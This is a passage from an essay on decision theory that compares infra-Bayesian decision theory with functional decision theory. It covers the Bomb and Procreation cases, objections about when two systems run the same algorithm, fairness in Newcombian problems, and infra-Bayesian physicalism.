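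The example doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. If it sees no bomb, the prediction doesn't depend on how the agent responds to a bomb, and even a UDT agent takes Right on seeing one. If the simulated agent sees the bomb, the objection applies fully to IBDT. Suppose escaping for free has utility 1, escaping for $100 has utility 0.999, and burning has utility 0. The policy of taking Left on seeing a bomb has utility 1 − 10⁻²⁴, since the bomb is almost never there, while taking Right has utility of about 0.999. Murphy gains nothing by mispredicting either policy. After the agent sees the bomb, its off-history utility preserves this ranking, so the agent takes Left.

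The agent would take Right and avoid the bomb if it doubted the predictor enough to give more than about 0.1% weight to a hypothesis on which the bomb is in Left whatever its policy. A Bayesian UDT agent with the same doubt would also take Right, but MacAskill's description of the case rules out such doubt.

Abram Demski argued in a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents end up in it. The story of Bomb implies that the agent could have seen an empty Left box, so Demski gives the usual defence of updatelessness, which judges a policy by how well it does across all the cases.

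Schwarz's Procreation case affects IBDT less than FDT. Having children would make the agent miserable, but its father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the agent would probably not exist, and it prefers a miserable life to none. So an FDT agent has children. If the father's choice always matches the agent's, the problem has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker with a perfect driver. Murphy can pick the copy in which the father had no children, because the agent is then never born and cannot act in a way that contradicts it. Both policies have a worst case of 0, so IBDT has no preference unless the agent uses an acausal hypothesis. The failure of pseudocausality costs the agent a million dollars in the full-box problem, but here it removes the recommendation to have children, which many people find absurd.

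### Objections to the foundations

MacAskill also argues that no physical fact determines whether two systems run the same algorithm. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. It computes a different function from ours if the sign means the same there, but the same function in a different notation if the sign's meaning is reversed. FDT's advice in Newcomb's problem would then depend on how someone interprets the predictor's outputs.

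Many predictors don't run anything like the agent's algorithm. One might predict from nationality, because Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. Levinstein and Soares accept that an FDT agent should two-box against a predictor who looks only at eye colour. MacAskill thinks this gives up much of FDT's original appeal, since the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

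These objections do not apply to IBDT in the same form, because its hypotheses do not mention algorithms. It matters only whether the contents of the box vary with the agent's policy. With an eye-colour predictor they don't, so an IBDT agent with the right hypothesis two-boxes. An agent that plays repeatedly could discover that the contents don't vary by trying both policies. In a single encounter, though, someone still has to decide which policies go with which outcomes, and IBDT offers no more guidance on this than FDT does.

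MacAskill adds that FDT must switch abruptly from two-boxing to one-boxing somewhere on the scale from a gene to a full predictor. An infra-Bayesian agent can divide its weight between the hypothesis that the box's contents depend on its policy and the hypothesis that they don't. If the first has weight w, one-boxing gains 1,000,000w dollars and costs $1,000, so the agent one-boxes when w is above 0.001. Its action still changes at that threshold, but the two options are equally good there. An FDT agent uncertain about its graph could reason the same way.

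Both critics dispute the claim that FDT agents get more utility. When both boxes are full, a CDT agent gets $1,000 more than an FDT agent. FDT agents do better only if we also count how often each kind of agent sees full boxes. MacAskill suggests that defenders of CDT evaluate dispositions separately from acts, as some already do in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz would design a CDT agent with enough pride to prefer being ruined to giving in.

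Yudkowsky and Soares reply that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour, but they do not define fairness formally. The 2025 definition of a Newcombian problem could serve as one such definition. Its only inputs are a policy and a sequence of observations, so two agents with the same policy get the same results, whatever theory led them to it. This excludes predictors who punish agents for believing in FDT. The critics' main disagreement with FDT is over whether an act should be judged by the policy it belongs to. The 2025 definition does not settle this, and the disagreement applies equally to IBDT.

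### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

In the 2021 interview on AXRP, Kosoy noted that reinforcement learning usually treats an agent as an input channel and an output channel, without modelling a physical world, and planned to use infra-Bayesianism to change this. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy introduced later that year, has hypotheses about which computations run in the world and what they output. The agent's own program is one of these computations, so a hypothesis can state that a twin or predictor runs it too. If the agent considers a different output, that output changes wherever the program runs. This is much closer to FDT's view and supplies part of the explanation that a belief function leaves out. It also brings back MacAskill's question of when a physical system counts as running a particular program, which the theory has to answer with a mathematical rule. The theory still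 doesn't fully agree with FDT, since a physicalist agent may two-box in the game with buttons A and B.
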